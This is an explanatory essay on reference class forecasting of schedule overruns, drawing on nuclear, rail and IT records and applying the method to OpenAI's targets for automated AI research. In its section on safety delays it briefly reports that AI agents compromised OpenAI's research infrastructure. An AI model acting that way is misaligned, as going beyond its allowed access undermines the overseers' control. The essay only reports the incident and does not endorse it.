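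*Uncovering the fragility of large-scale engineering project networks* (2020) found that poor project performance had a correlation of 0.72 with the size of these chains of delay. The reported p-value of 0.0058 implies a sample of only about a dozen projects, so the true correlation could be much weaker.

Tasks can also run late together because they share a supplier or a team. *The Project Scheduling Interdiction Problem with Delay Groups* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2026) gives the example of the Boeing 787, an airliner with about fifty main suppliers. Shortages of shared parts, especially fasteners, slowed many assembly tasks at once and contributed to years of delay.

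Planners who treat delays with a shared cause as independent will underestimate the chance of the worst case. Suppose each of five consecutive tasks has a 10% chance of slipping by two months. The expected total delay is one month, whether or not the tasks share a supplier. If the risks are independent, the chance that all five slip, for a total of ten months, is one in 100,000. If all five slip whenever a shared supplier is late, and only then, the chance is one in ten.

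Whole projects can be linked in the same way. GAO warned in 2007 that delays spread across weapons programs that depend on one another. At the time, the Pentagon was planning several very large systems that needed separate programs to finish at matching times.

### A checklist for choosing a class

A forecaster can use the following questions to pick out similar past projects. If too few remain, including projects from other industries is probably better than mixing mature technologies with immature ones.

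| Question | How to use the answer |
|---|---|
| Maturity: what is the level of the least mature essential part? | Below level 6, use projects that also started with unproven parts, and allow for a wide spread. |
| Novelty: has anyone built one of this size for this use? | If not, use first-of-a-kind projects, even if every part is mature. |
| Repetition: how many identical units has the builder finished, and how fast? | Use the record of repeated builds only if the builder has already reached the planned rate. |
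| Dependence on other projects: what must arrive from outside, and which tasks share a supplier or team? | Use projects that had to wait for similar deliveries, and check whether those deliveries are already late. |
| The date: who set it, at what stage, and was it a target, a commitment or a forecast? | Use slip factors that count from the same kind of date. If the speaker was seeking money or approval, look for past dates that people set for the same reason. |

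## Turning past overruns into a forecast

Once a forecaster has chosen comparable projects, reference class forecasting needs little more than a sorted list. In 2006 Flyvbjerg presented its first practical use, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a class of finished projects that resemble the new one.
2. Calculate how far each of them overran its schedule, and sort the overruns from lowest to highest.
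3. Decide what chance of finishing late is acceptable, and find the overrun that only that share of past projects exceeded. This is the uplift.
4. Add the uplift to the planned duration. Adjust the result only if hard evidence shows that the new project is more or less risky than the class.

The calculation in the last step is:

corrected duration = planned duration × (1 + uplift)

### A worked example from nuclear construction

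*Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) applies the method to Switzerland's plan to bury its nuclear waste. Oxford Global Projects carried out the study for a Swiss energy foundation that had already called for larger reserves. The study's schedule class contains 200 finished projects (177 power plants and 23 waste stores), measured from the decision to build.

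| Accepted chance of finishing later | Percentile | Uplift | A ten-year plan becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | P5 | 0% | 10 years |
| 75% | P25 | 28% | 12.8 years |
| 50% | P50 | 40% | 14 years |
| 25% | P75 | 89% | 18.9 years |
| 20% | P80 | 104% | 20.4 years |
| 10% | P90 | 145% | 24.5 years |
| 5% | P95 | 163% | 26.3 years |

The recorded overruns run from −15% to 2,200%, so the same ten-year plan could take anything from 8.5 years to 230.

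The right percentile depends on what the date is for. P50 is the natural choice for a single best guess. Organizations often use P80 for an important project, and decision makers on High Speed 2, a British railway, asked for 95% certainty.

These percentiles are approximate. The uplift is 40% at both P45 and P50, then jumps to 60% at P55. If the 200 projects are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true median runs from just under 40% to just over 60%, or from about 14 to 16 years for a ten-year plan. The same calculation for the P80 gives a range of about 19 to 23 years.

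The Swiss planners expect a final decision to build in 2031 and a working store for high-level waste in 2060. The P50 uplift moves the 2060 date to about 2072, and the P80 uplift to about 2090.

The study recommends requiring hard evidence for any adjustment, because a weaker standard would let optimism back into the forecast. A builder's record of finishing the same design several times would qualify, but confidence in the new team would not, since the planners of the 200 past projects presumably had confidence in their teams too.

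A forecaster also has to check whether the plan already includes a reserve, and whether the past plans did. Swiss planners had added 23% to their cost estimate to cover risk. That would have been enough for 28% of past projects if their original estimates contained no reserve, about 17% if they included a 10% reserve, and only 3% if they included about 20%. The consultants could not find out how much reserve the old estimates contained. Spare time in a schedule causes the same problem.

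### Forecasting a project that is already late

Suppose the ten-year nuclear project is still unfinished after 14 years, a 40% overrun. Half of the past projects had finished by the time they were 40% over schedule, so those projects are no longer a guide to this one. Of the 100 that remain, half overran by 89% or less, so the median forecast is now 18.9 years from the start.

If the project is still unfinished after 20.4 years, only the slowest 40 past projects remain. Their median is the P90 of the original list, 24.5 years.

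| Years since the decision to build | Past projects still unfinished at this stage | Median finish | Median wait ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 14 years | 14 years |
| 14 | 100 | 18.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 20.4 | 40 | 24.5 years | 4.1 years |
| 24.5 | 20 | 26.3 years | 1.8 years |

The same approach works for any percentile. If a share *p* of past projects had finished by this stage, the new forecast for a chance *q* of finishing is at this percentile of the original list:

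*p* + *q* × (1 − *p*)

At 14 years *p* is 0.5, so the new P80 is at 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. That is again 24.5 years.

The expected finish moves later because each year that passes without a finish rules out the earlier dates. Life expectancy works the same way: an 80-year-old can expect to die at a greater age than a newborn can, even though the 80-year-old's health hasn't improved. A forecaster can therefore move the date back from 14 years to 18.9 without having discovered a new problem or made a mistake at the start.

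In the nuclear record, the finish date moves back more slowly than time passes, so the remaining wait still gets shorter. If overruns have a fat tail, the wait can get longer. Under the power law given earlier for late IT projects, the share still unfinished halves each time the elapsed time grows by a factor of 2^(1÷2.3), or about 1.35. The median remaining wait is therefore always 35% of the time spent so far. A ten-year project unfinished at 14 years would have a median finish of 18.9 years, a wait of 4.9 years. If it were still unfinished at 20.4 years, the median finish would be 27.6 years, a wait of 7.2 years.

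These forecasts also assume that the project will finish, because the class contains only finished projects. Suppose that, besides the 200 nuclear projects that finished, builders had abandoned another 50. The median for all 250 would be about 17 years instead of 14. The P80 would be 230 years, because 200 is 80% of 250 and the P80 would therefore fall on the last of the 200 to finish.

Elapsed time is a crude measure of progress, and someone with access to the project can use a better one. According to the nuclear study, planners' forecasts are typically reliable when construction is 70% to 80% complete. But the launch date NASA gave for the Webb telescope in September 2017 was far too early, even though more than 80% of the time from the baseline to that date had already passed.

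A forecaster can start with a forecast based on the reference class and adjust it as progress reports come in. Kim and Reinschmidt proposed a version of this in 2011, as Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) report in *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 articles. The review also cites a study in which Bordley combined a reference class with a model of the project and got a smaller error than with either alone, although the test used simulated decisions.

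Other methods use the project's own schedule. *Bayesian-Monte Carlo Schedule Updating for Construction Digital Twins* (2026) simulates a construction schedule many times and calculates the average finish date, the share of runs that miss the target, and how often each task falls on the critical path. This requires the project's internal schedule, which outsiders rarely have.

### A formula for very long delays

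The slowest projects in any record are too few to show the shape of the tail. Vazquez (2023), in *Emerge of scaling in project schedules*, tried to derive that shape from how schedules work. He had data on 118 construction schedules, each with at least 1,000 activities.

Vazquez starts from the individual activities. A project can finish less than *z* days late only if no activity is late by more than *z* days plus its own spare time. Multiplying together each activity's chance of staying within that limit gives the chance for the whole project. When he set all the spare time to zero, the result hardly changed, so in this model a project's delay is roughly the longest delay of any single activity.

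Extreme value theory describes the largest of many random quantities. Vazquez used it to get this formula for the chance that a project's delay is at most *z*:

G(*z*) = exp(−(*z*c ÷ *z*)^(1÷*s*))

Here *z*c is the typical delay for a project of that kind, and about 37% of projects are delayed by no more than this. A higher *s* thickens the tail, making extreme delays more common. Vazquez concluded that *s* equals 1 if the delays of individual activities are lognormal, as his data suggest.

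Solving the formula for *z* with *s* = 1 gives the delay at any percentile *p*:

*z* = *z*c ÷ (−ln *p*)

The P50 is then 1.44 times the typical delay, the P80 is 4.48 times and the P95 is 19.5 times. Dividing one percentile by another cancels out the typical delay, so the formula can be compared with the nuclear record.

| | P80 overrun ÷ P50 overrun | P95 overrun ÷ P50 overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Formula with *s* = 1 | 3.1 | 13.5 |
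| Nuclear projects | 2.6 | 4.1 |

The formula and the record roughly agree up to the P80, but the formula's P95 is much higher. For a ten-year plan, using the nuclear P50 overrun of 40%, the formula gives a P80 of 22.4 years, close to the recorded 20.4. It gives a P95 of 64 years, compared with the recorded 26.3.

By the formula, about 31 of the 200 nuclear projects should have overrun by more than 163%, but only about ten did, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The worst case fits the formula better, because the formula implies that two or three projects in 200 would overrun by more than 2,200%. The nuclear tail therefore seems much thinner than the formula suggests for most late projects, but it still contains at least one extreme delay. A forecaster can use the P80 with some confidence, but the P95 is only a rough figure. With *s* = 1, the formula can't give a usable average delay,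 because that average is infinite.

Deriving *s* = 1 from lognormal delays also appears to be a mistake. The standard result is that the distribution of the largest of many lognormal quantities approaches a Gumbel distribution, which has a much thinner tail. If 1,000 activities are equally long and their delays have the spread that Vazquez fitted to real activities, the longest delay has a P80 about 1.5 times its P50 and a P95 about 2.3 times its P50. The nuclear ratios fall between these figures and those from his formula.

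The model's forecasts for actual schedules are also hard to believe. It gives one project a 95% chance of finishing more than 42 years late and another the same chance of finishing more than 13 years late. For most of the others, the equivalent figure is around ten years. Yet about four in ten railways in the British transport study finished on time. One likely reason for the model's long delays is that it leaves out how managers respond when work falls behind, such as by reordering tasks or hiring more people.

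Vazquez notes that adding 40% to any plan assumes that delays grow in proportion to planned duration, and he knows of no argument that justifies this. In his model, doubling the length of a project's longest activity increases the typical delay by only about 60%. If delays grew with planned duration at that rate, the median delay for the 29-year Swiss plan would be about 8 years instead of nearly 12.

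Vazquez found that his scaling made projects more comparable than dividing by planned duration did, but he tested it on delays calculated by his model rather than recorded delays. Until someone tests it on recorded delays, a forecaster can make the comparison more reliable by choosing past projects that were planned to take about as long as the new one.

### Tests against other forecasting methods

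In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) used real project data to compare reference class forecasting with two common methods, and it performed better than both for cost and time. The first method, Monte Carlo simulation, draws a random duration for each task from a range, calculates the finish date and repeats this many times. The second, earned value management, compares the work done so far with the work planned by that date and projects the difference forward.

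That result is encouraging, but according to Cantarelli and colleagues, the test covered only one construction project, and the method did better than the alternatives only when the past projects were similar enough to it. The researchers tried four classes, from construction projects in general down to the finishing of offices. They also judged how stable each forecast was, which favors a method whose forecast is fixed at the start. In 2017 Batselier and Vanhoucke tested 23 finished construction projects, and reference class forecasting again did better than both alternatives.

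Monte Carlo simulation can also use past data, but planners still choose many of its assumptions. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* therefore calls it a "semi outside view".

In *Reference Class Forecasting and Machine Learning for Improved Offshore Oil and Gas*, Natarajan (2022) used reference class forecasting to set both cost and schedule uplifts for oil and gas projects, whose overruns had fat tails. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, the method beat conventional forecasting on these projects, and machine learning models trained on the same records did better still. For *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021) interviewed 76 project managers about what makes projects similar. In their sample of 52 projects, matching on more properties made forecasts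 more accurate but left fewer projects in each class, which made the results less reliable.

Most of the other tests that Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed are about cost, and their results vary:

| Projects | Result |
|---|---|
| 420 public buildings in Turkey | Best method before design, but regression and a related method did better afterwards |
| 110 transport projects in Iceland | No clear reason to change the existing method, which already worked well |
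| Decommissioning of nine US nuclear plants | Traditional methods sometimes did better at moderate confidence levels, while the reference class tended to do better at higher levels of risk |
| Road projects in Australia | A detailed estimate of each risk did better, but the sample was small |

The Turkish result suggests that the method is most useful before design, when planners know much less about the project itself than they will afterward and so gain more from the record of past projects. A company's first announcement of a date usually comes early, when a reference class helps most.

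In *Reducing risks in megaprojects*, Baerenbold (2023) also reviews the research for practitioners and presents the method as a potential remedy for overruns. Cantarelli and colleagues are more cautious. They find substantial evidence for the method but note that many of the favorable studies cover few projects or a narrow range of them.

### Results in Britain and Denmark

In most of these tests, researchers calculate what the method would have predicted for projects that had already finished. Britain offers a better test because the Treasury made the method mandatory in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) covers 39 large British transport projects that the government approved after that date. Their costs overran by 5% on average, compared with 38% for 50 large public projects of various kinds in an earlier Treasury study.

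Some of that improvement arises because the later budgets include an uplift, and a higher budget produces a smaller overrun even if the project costs the same. The method is meant to reduce overruns this way, but the reduction doesn't show that the projects were better managed. A change in the mix of projects could also have affected the average.

Park also compared the British projects with 68 American ones whose planners had used Monte Carlo simulation. The British budgets were supposed to give each project a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% did. The American budgets were supposed to give a 70% chance, but only 53% did. The British result could easily be luck, since 39 projects with an even chance would do at least that well about one time in ten, but the American shortfall is too large to be explained that way.

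Extreme overruns can still happen with the method. The median British project came in about 5% under budget, but the worst overran by 176%.

Park's study can't show whether the method improves date forecasts, because the Department for Transport applied it only to costs. The Treasury had required it for costs, durations and benefits.

Rail Net Denmark, which manages Denmark's railways, used reference class forecasting to set the budget for replacing all the country's railway signals, and parliament granted 23.6 billion kroner for the project in 2009. But by about 2017, its new managers expected to spend the entire reserve of 4.3 billion kroner, finish at least nine years late and deliver less than promised (Themsen 2019, *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*).

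Themsen concludes that the method doesn't make estimates more accurate, because no technique can remove the interests and biases of the people who produce them. One failure is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, since one project in five will exceed its P80 even when forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But the case shows that a reserve of money doesn't protect a schedule, and that staying close to budget can mean little if the project is late and has been cut back.

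### Setting uplifts in Hong Kong

Hong Kong's government tested the method on cost and time. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects* (Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok, 2016) used records from 25 road projects to calculate uplifts for three stages of approval.

| Stage | P50 schedule uplift | P80 schedule uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Government broadly accepts the project | 26% | 75% |
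| Government earmarks resources for it | 22% | 53% |
| Legislators approve the funding | 8% | 26% |

A road scheduled to take six years at the earliest planning stage would take about 7.6 years at P50 and 10.5 at P80. The median uplift falls sharply as planning advances, but in the British transport study it was the same at every stage. This difference is another reason to doubt the British figures for the early stages.

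The researchers tested their cost uplifts by leaving out one project at a time, calculating the uplift from the rest and checking whether it would have covered the missing project. The P50 uplift was enough for 9 of 18 projects, and the P80 for 14. They took this as evidence that the class was robust, but any 18 different overruns would give nine successes at P50. The median of the other 17 is always above a missing project from the lower half of the list and below one from the upper half. The P80 result is largely fixed for similar reasons. A real test would calculate uplifts from older projects and apply them to later ones.

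### Objections and replies

Besides the objections about data quality and the choice of class, both discussed earlier, there are some that would apply even if the data and the class were perfect.

Critics such as Love and Pinto argue that past overruns can measure known risks but not true surprises. The nuclear study answers that the past projects had surprises too, so their overruns already include delays nobody had listed in advance. This is a good answer as long as surprises are about as common and serious as before, but it fails if a new project faces a kind of trouble none of the past ones could have had.

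Others doubt that optimism causes overruns at all. They point to honest error and complexity, and some studies have found that planners were too pessimistic. If similar planners have missed their dates by a median of 40%, a forecaster can still reasonably apply a 40% correction, whether the cause was optimism, deceit or difficult work, as long as the new date comes from the same kind of process.

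Deceptive estimates may still be harder to correct. Flyvbjerg expected the method to do little where political pressure was the main cause of bad estimates. Kahneman told Park that it should help there too, as long as an independent body checks the numbers. Park's British results favor Kahneman's view, since politics plays a large part in public transport projects. However, the study didn't measure how much of the earlier overrun was deliberate.

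Planners can also learn to cheat the correction. If a planner wants an official schedule of ten years and knows that the ministry will add 40%, she can submit a plan of just over seven years. Cantarelli and colleagues recommend having one team make the original estimate and another apply the uplift, and holding people accountable for accuracy. Updating the reference class would eventually expose the practice, because plans that are too short would produce larger overruns, but this could take decades for projects as slow as nuclear plants.

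Large uplifts are hard to accept, so politicians may settle for smaller ones. Cantarelli and colleagues ask whether an uplift of 20% to 30% would be too small to cover the likely overrun but large enough to encourage waste. The nuclear record supports the concern that it would be too small. A 20% uplift would have been enough for only a fifth of those projects, and a 30% uplift for just over a quarter.

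Flyvbjerg and Gardner propose preventing the worst delays instead of allowing for them in advance. That makes sense for a project's managers, but nobody has worked out how much a given precaution should reduce the uplift. Until someone does, a forecaster should be wary when planners claim a large reduction for their precautions.

A uniform uplift also ignores differences between projects. The Department for Transport's *Transport Appraisal Review* (2026), a panel's study of how Britain appraises transport schemes, calls estimates of optimism bias "of little value unless they accurately differentiate between projects". The panel wants cost estimates to reflect details such as geology, permits and likely causes of delay. It also heard of cases where planners had relied on extremely outdated information.

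An average correction helps when most estimates err in the same direction, even if it is too large for some projects and too small for others, so "of little value" goes too far. The panel is right that a tunnel through difficult rock should not get the same forecast as a simple road, but detailed adjustments also give planners more chances to argue that their own project is the exception. The best compromise is the rule in step 4, which allows any adjustment that evidence from finished projects supports. The Department for Transport's *TAG* (2021), a workbook of overrun curves last updated in 2023, makes this easier.

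A more cautious forecast can also lead officials to reject good projects. Jenkins and colleagues examined 57 hydroelectric projects financed by the World Bank and found that the method would have prevented some bad investments but also ruled out some worthwhile ones. This problem comes from how officials use the forecast, not from its accuracy. They could, for example, compare a project's benefits with its P50 cost and use the P80 only to decide how much money to keep in reserve.

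The most practical worry with a longer schedule is that people will use all the time they are given. If managers have 20 years to finish a 10-year job, they may let the work expand until it takes 20. The long schedule would then look like an accurate forecast even though it had caused the delay.

In Hong Kong, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no strong evidence that this had happened with money, since half of the road projects cost less than their early budgets. They still recommend dividing the reserve among levels of management. In their example, the contract manager controls an extra 10%, the project manager another 10%, and senior officials responsible for many projects a further 20%. Managers can then draw on the larger reserves only when there is a real need.

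The same approach could work for schedules. A team could keep its ten-year target while the people who depend on the finished plant prepare for it to take 14 or 20 years. An outsider who corrects a public date avoids the problem, because a private forecast of 14 years doesn't give the builders more time.

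## Correcting a date announced by a technology leader

An outsider can correct a company's announced date without seeing its internal schedule:

1. Write down the speaker's exact words and the day of the announcement.
2. Define the milestone precisely enough that a believer and a skeptic would agree on whether it has arrived.
3. Decide whether the date is a target, a commitment or a median forecast.
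4. Count the time from the announcement to the promised date.
5. Multiply that time by the P50 and P80 slip factors of similar projects, preferably ones whose planners gave the same kind of date.
6. Count both results forward from the announcement and report them as a range.

Suppose a chief executive says in January 2027 that her company will sell a household robot within five years, which means by January 2032. A robot vacuum cleaner would already qualify, so the forecaster needs a stricter test, such as a robot on general sale that can clear a table and load the dishwasher in a home it has never seen. If the P50 factor is 1.4 and the P80 factor is 2.04, the five years become 7 and 10.2 years. The forecast is then an even chance by January 2034 and an 80% chance by about March 2037, if the company can build such a robot at all.

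### How far ordinary slippage moves a date

The factors in that example come from the nuclear projects in the Swiss waste study. The next table adds the median for railways and the mean for NASA programs that started at technology readiness level 4, when engineers had tested the components only in a laboratory.

| Announced | × 1.2 (rail median) | × 1.4 (nuclear median) | × 1.78 (mean at level 4) | × 2.04 (nuclear P80) |
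|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.4 years | 2.8 years | 3.6 years | 4.1 years |
| 5 years | 6 years | 7 years | 8.9 years | 10.2 years |
| 10 years | 12 years | 14 years | 17.8 years | 20.4 years |

The 1.78 is a mean, so the median for such programs may be lower.

With ordinary slippage, a technology promised in two years takes about three or four. Taking twenty years would require a slip factor of 10, which is very rare. Only about one nuclear project in twenty took more than 2.6 times as long as planned. For IT projects, the power law given earlier implies that about three in a thousand take more than ten times as long as planned, if half of them run late. The worst nuclear project took 23 times its planned duration, which would turn two years into 46.

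The usual delays therefore don't justify a forecast that work promised in two years will take twenty. That forecast needs a separate argument, for example that nobody yet knows how to do the work, or that the speaker doesn't believe the date.

### OpenAI's goals for automated research

In a livestream on October 28, 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was planning for "quite capable AI research interns" by September 2026 and a "fully automated AI researcher by March of 2028", according to the transcript of *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (Altman, Pachocki and Zaremba, 2025). The website that hosts the transcript dates the video November 25. Counting from that day instead of October 28 would shorten the time allowed for the first goal by about 8%.

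Pachocki presented these as internal goals and said that OpenAI "may be quite wrong" about the dates. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called them "plausible" and added, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before." Both spoke of the dates as targets, but The Information, a technology news outlet, described them as a "very specific prediction". A forecaster who read them that way would give March 2028 more weight than OpenAI's statements support.

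The first goal was 11 months away and the second 29 months away. Counting forward from October 2025 gives these dates:

| Slip factor | Research intern | Automated researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (as announced) | September 2026 | March 2028 |
| 1.2 | November 2026 | September 2028 |
| 1.4 | January 2027 | March 2029 |
| 1.78 | June 2027 | February 2030 |
| 2.04 | August 2027 | September 2030 |

The correction may be too small. The nuclear factors are measured from the decision to build, and a research target that the speaker calls merely plausible could slip further than a project that has already reached that decision.

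### Whether the intern arrived on time

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". Altman repeated the claim to developers three weeks later, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*. If the claim is correct, the slip factor is about 0.9, and the nuclear median would have put the intern's arrival four months too late.

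OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result.

That is a fair complaint, but OpenAI did say roughly what it meant before the deadline. In March 2026, five months after OpenAI announced the date and six months before the deadline, Pachocki told MIT Technology Review that an intern was a system you could delegate tasks to that "would take a person a few days", according to an excerpt in DrWeb's Domain's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026).

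The October wording was more demanding in one respect, because the interns were supposed to "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a lot of computing power. Altman's summary on X mentioned hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that run AI models. The September definition doesn't include the speedup for researchers or the large amount of computing power.

OpenAI reports signs of acceleration. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of effort from coding agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) for every workday of human labor. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. But the company's computing power had also grown, and OpenAI warned that research as a whole probably wouldn't speed up as much as these figures had risen.

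A larger problem is that the definition has no minimum success rate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of research tasks that agents completed without human help, based on OpenAI's own estimates:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the type of work, with estimates of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. These time bands stop at eight hours, while OpenAI's definition of an intern includes tasks of a few days.

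Success without help is a stricter test than OpenAI's definition, which allows human direction. In the six months before the September announcement, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The success rates may also overstate the agents' ability. For the September figures, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Researchers also chose which tasks to delegate, and they presumably kept some of the hardest work for themselves.

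Suppose a forecaster had decided in October 2025 that an intern must complete half of all four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. The rate rose by 22 percentage points in seven months, or about three points a month. At that pace it would reach 50% in March 2027, for a slip factor of 1.5. A threshold of 80% would move the date to December 2027 and raise the slip factor to 2.4. Progress may not be linear, but the result depends heavily on the threshold, which OpenAI never announced.

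### The changing description of the 2028 researcher

The wording of the second goal has also changed, though its date has not. In October 2025, Pachocki described a system "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". In June 2026, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) said that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems "in tandem with our own researchers". In September, OpenAI described an automated researcher that could work under human supervision, and said it was making strong progress toward the same date. Fortune (2026) described the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions.

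A single machine could fit all of these descriptions, or different machines could meet them years apart. The June version is the easiest to satisfy. In August 2026, agents accounted for about 76% of the research organization's working time, or 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. By that measure, OpenAI met its goal 19 months early.

But working time is a poor measure of who does the research. High-level planning was only a tiny part of the agents' output, and people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. In November OpenAI said that "humans are still central to AI development", as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

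The softer wording in June doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI had lowered its aim. Altman and Pachocki were writing for the general public, and they also wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want". But a forecaster who waits until 2028 to choose which description to judge the goal by can make it look early or late.

Pachocki suggested a better test, perhaps without intending to, in a spring 2026 podcast interview that The Transcript Desk transcribed as *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. He distinguished an AI intern from a full AI researcher by how long it can work alone and how specific its instructions must be. An intern might test a particular idea for improving a model. He did not expect a system that year to be able to act on an instruction as broad as "Go improve model capability."

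A forecaster could turn that remark into a rule. Under this rule, the automated researcher has arrived when OpenAI gives a system a broad instruction of this kind, the system works for three months without anyone stepping in, and the company uses the resulting improvement in one of its main models. Three months is arbitrary, but setting it now keeps the forecaster from changing it later to suit the result. The forecaster should also decide now what to do if OpenAI doesn't publish enough to apply the rule, such as asking a named outside expert to judge.

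### Margins, medians and restarted clocks

Some companies add spare time before they announce a date. If engineers plan for 24 months and their company promises 30, multiplying the plan by 1.4 gives about 34 months, while multiplying the promise by 1.4 gives 42. A forecaster who starts from the promise therefore gets a date about eight months too late. OpenAI's dates probably contain little or no spare time, because OpenAI warned that it might fail, and a company that had padded its schedule would have less reason to give that warning.

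If a leader's date is already a reliable median forecast, it should be kept as the P50. Suppose a company's chief scientist has beaten her past dates as often as she has missed them, and she now gives a median of five years. Her P50 is five years, and if her projects have the same relative spread as the nuclear ones, her P80 is about 7.3 years (5 × 2.04 ÷ 1.4). A forecaster who multiplied her date by 1.4 would report an even chance of success within seven years when the true chance is almost 80%.

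If a speaker calls a date a median without having any such record, it is safer to apply the correction.

The correction becomes too small if a forecaster recalculates it from the day a date is repeated instead of the day it was first announced. When OpenAI repeated its March 2028 date in September 2026, 18 months remained. Multiplying 18 months by 1.4 gives October 2028, five months earlier than the original corrected date, even though OpenAI had not changed its plan. A forecaster who recalculated again in February 2028, with one month left, would add less than two weeks.

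The forecaster should keep counting from October 2025 and can update the forecast for the time already passed, as with any late project. If OpenAI has no automated researcher by March 2029, the median forecast based on the nuclear record moves to about May 2030. An earlier date would need evidence of progress beyond a repeated promise.

Restarting the clock is worse when the promised date keeps moving. Suppose a company says in 2020 that its product will arrive in 2025, in 2023 that it will arrive in 2028, and in 2026 that it will arrive in 2031. Applying a factor of 1.4 to each announcement gives 2027, 2030 and 2033. Each forecast looks cautious, but the forecast date moves six years later between 2020 and 2026. ITER's promised first operation has similarly stayed eight to ten years away.

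Counting from the first announcement gives a more useful warning. By 2026 the company has spent six years on a five-year job, and even if it meets its latest date, the job will have taken eleven years, a slip factor of 2.2. The forecaster should restart the count only if the company has replaced the product with a different one, and should then record the original goal as unmet.

### Incentives and private knowledge

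People disagree about whether a technology leader's date needs this correction, a larger one or none. Skeptics point out that early dates attract money, staff and attention, and a company planning to spend heavily has good reason to make the payoff look close. In the October 2025 livestream, Altman also said OpenAI's infrastructure commitments came to about $1.4 trillion, and that it would need much more if its research succeeded.

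An announced date can be useful even when the technology leader has an incentive to exaggerate, though some skeptics would ignore it, as they would a cryptocurrency executive's forecast for cryptocurrency. A local government that wants money for a tunnel has a similar incentive, but its schedules still contain information because past projects of that kind give a fairly stable record of how wrong such schedules tend to be. An incentive to exaggerate is a reason to correct a date using other exaggerated dates, and perhaps to choose a factor from the upper part of the range.

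Continued funding from investors who can examine a company's plans is weaker evidence for its announced dates than it sounds. Defenders argue that these investors would lose money if the dates were empty talk. But an investor who expects to make twenty times the original stake if the company succeeds can rationally invest with a 10% chance of success, without believing that March 2028 is the most likely date, or even a likely one.

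Leaders sometimes make similar claims when they are not trying to sell anything. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprinted a joint statement whose backers included the chief executives of the AI companies Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. According to the statement, the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and society may need the option to buy time. A company that only wanted to promote its products would have little reason to ask for a way to slow down, although warnings that AI is dangerously powerful can also be good publicity. The statement supports the view that leaders sincerely expect automation soon, but it gives no date, so it doesn't support a forecast of any particular month.

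The best argument against a large correction is that leaders know about work they have not released. When an audience member asked in October 2025 how far ahead OpenAI's internal models were of its public ones, Pachocki said the company expected rapid progress but was not withholding "something extremely crazy". Altman said OpenAI had many of the necessary pieces and could predict fairly well what they would do together. Outsiders could not have known this. The intern then arrived on time by OpenAI's own measure.

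A leader's private knowledge does not by itself justify a smaller slip factor. The planners of nuclear plants, railways and spacecraft also knew more about their projects than outsiders did, and the slip factors measure how late those projects finished anyway. To justify a smaller factor, a leader's knowledge would have to be better than what insiders usually have. A leader who already has most of the pieces may still finish late, since spacecraft schedules slip most after engineers start putting the pieces together.

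In AI research, unlike construction, better agents can help build their successors. This could shorten the work, but OpenAI's leaders already expected it when they chose their dates, so counting it again would make the forecast too early. OpenAI also expects computing power and the tasks hardest to automate to become the new bottlenecks.

Safety problems could slow the work too. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training, and paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks. Two weeks is less than 2% of 29 months, and a slip factor of 1.4 would mean a delay of almost a year. Longer pauses are possible, since OpenAI has said it will slow or stop development if it can't make a system safe enough.

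When a company pauses work on one model, some research continues. After OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, the computing power it assigned to experiments with models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Experiments on other models used about 85% of the freed capacity, but work on weaker models may do little to bring an automated researcher closer.

A leader's own record is better evidence than either incentives or private knowledge. Suppose a forecaster initially considers OpenAI's dates equally likely to follow the record of nuclear schedules, of which 7% held, or that of IT schedules, of which about half held. If OpenAI did meet its first goal on time, the odds become 50 to 7 in favor of the IT record, a probability of about 88%. The IT record alone, with a median overrun of 0% and a P80 overrun of 58%, gives the automated researcher a P50 of March 2028 and a P80 of August 2029.

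That calculation gives OpenAI full credit for the intern. If the company would have declared success in September 2026 whatever its agents could do, the declaration isn't evidence of progress and the odds stay even. The intern was also the easier goal, since it was only 11 months away and Pachocki already thought it "quite close". A reasonable forecast therefore puts the P50 between March 2028 and March 2029 and the P80 between August 2029 and September 2030, if OpenAI can reach the harder goal at all. A forecaster who gives OpenAI little credit for the intern should use the later dates.

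## Whether project records apply to open-ended research

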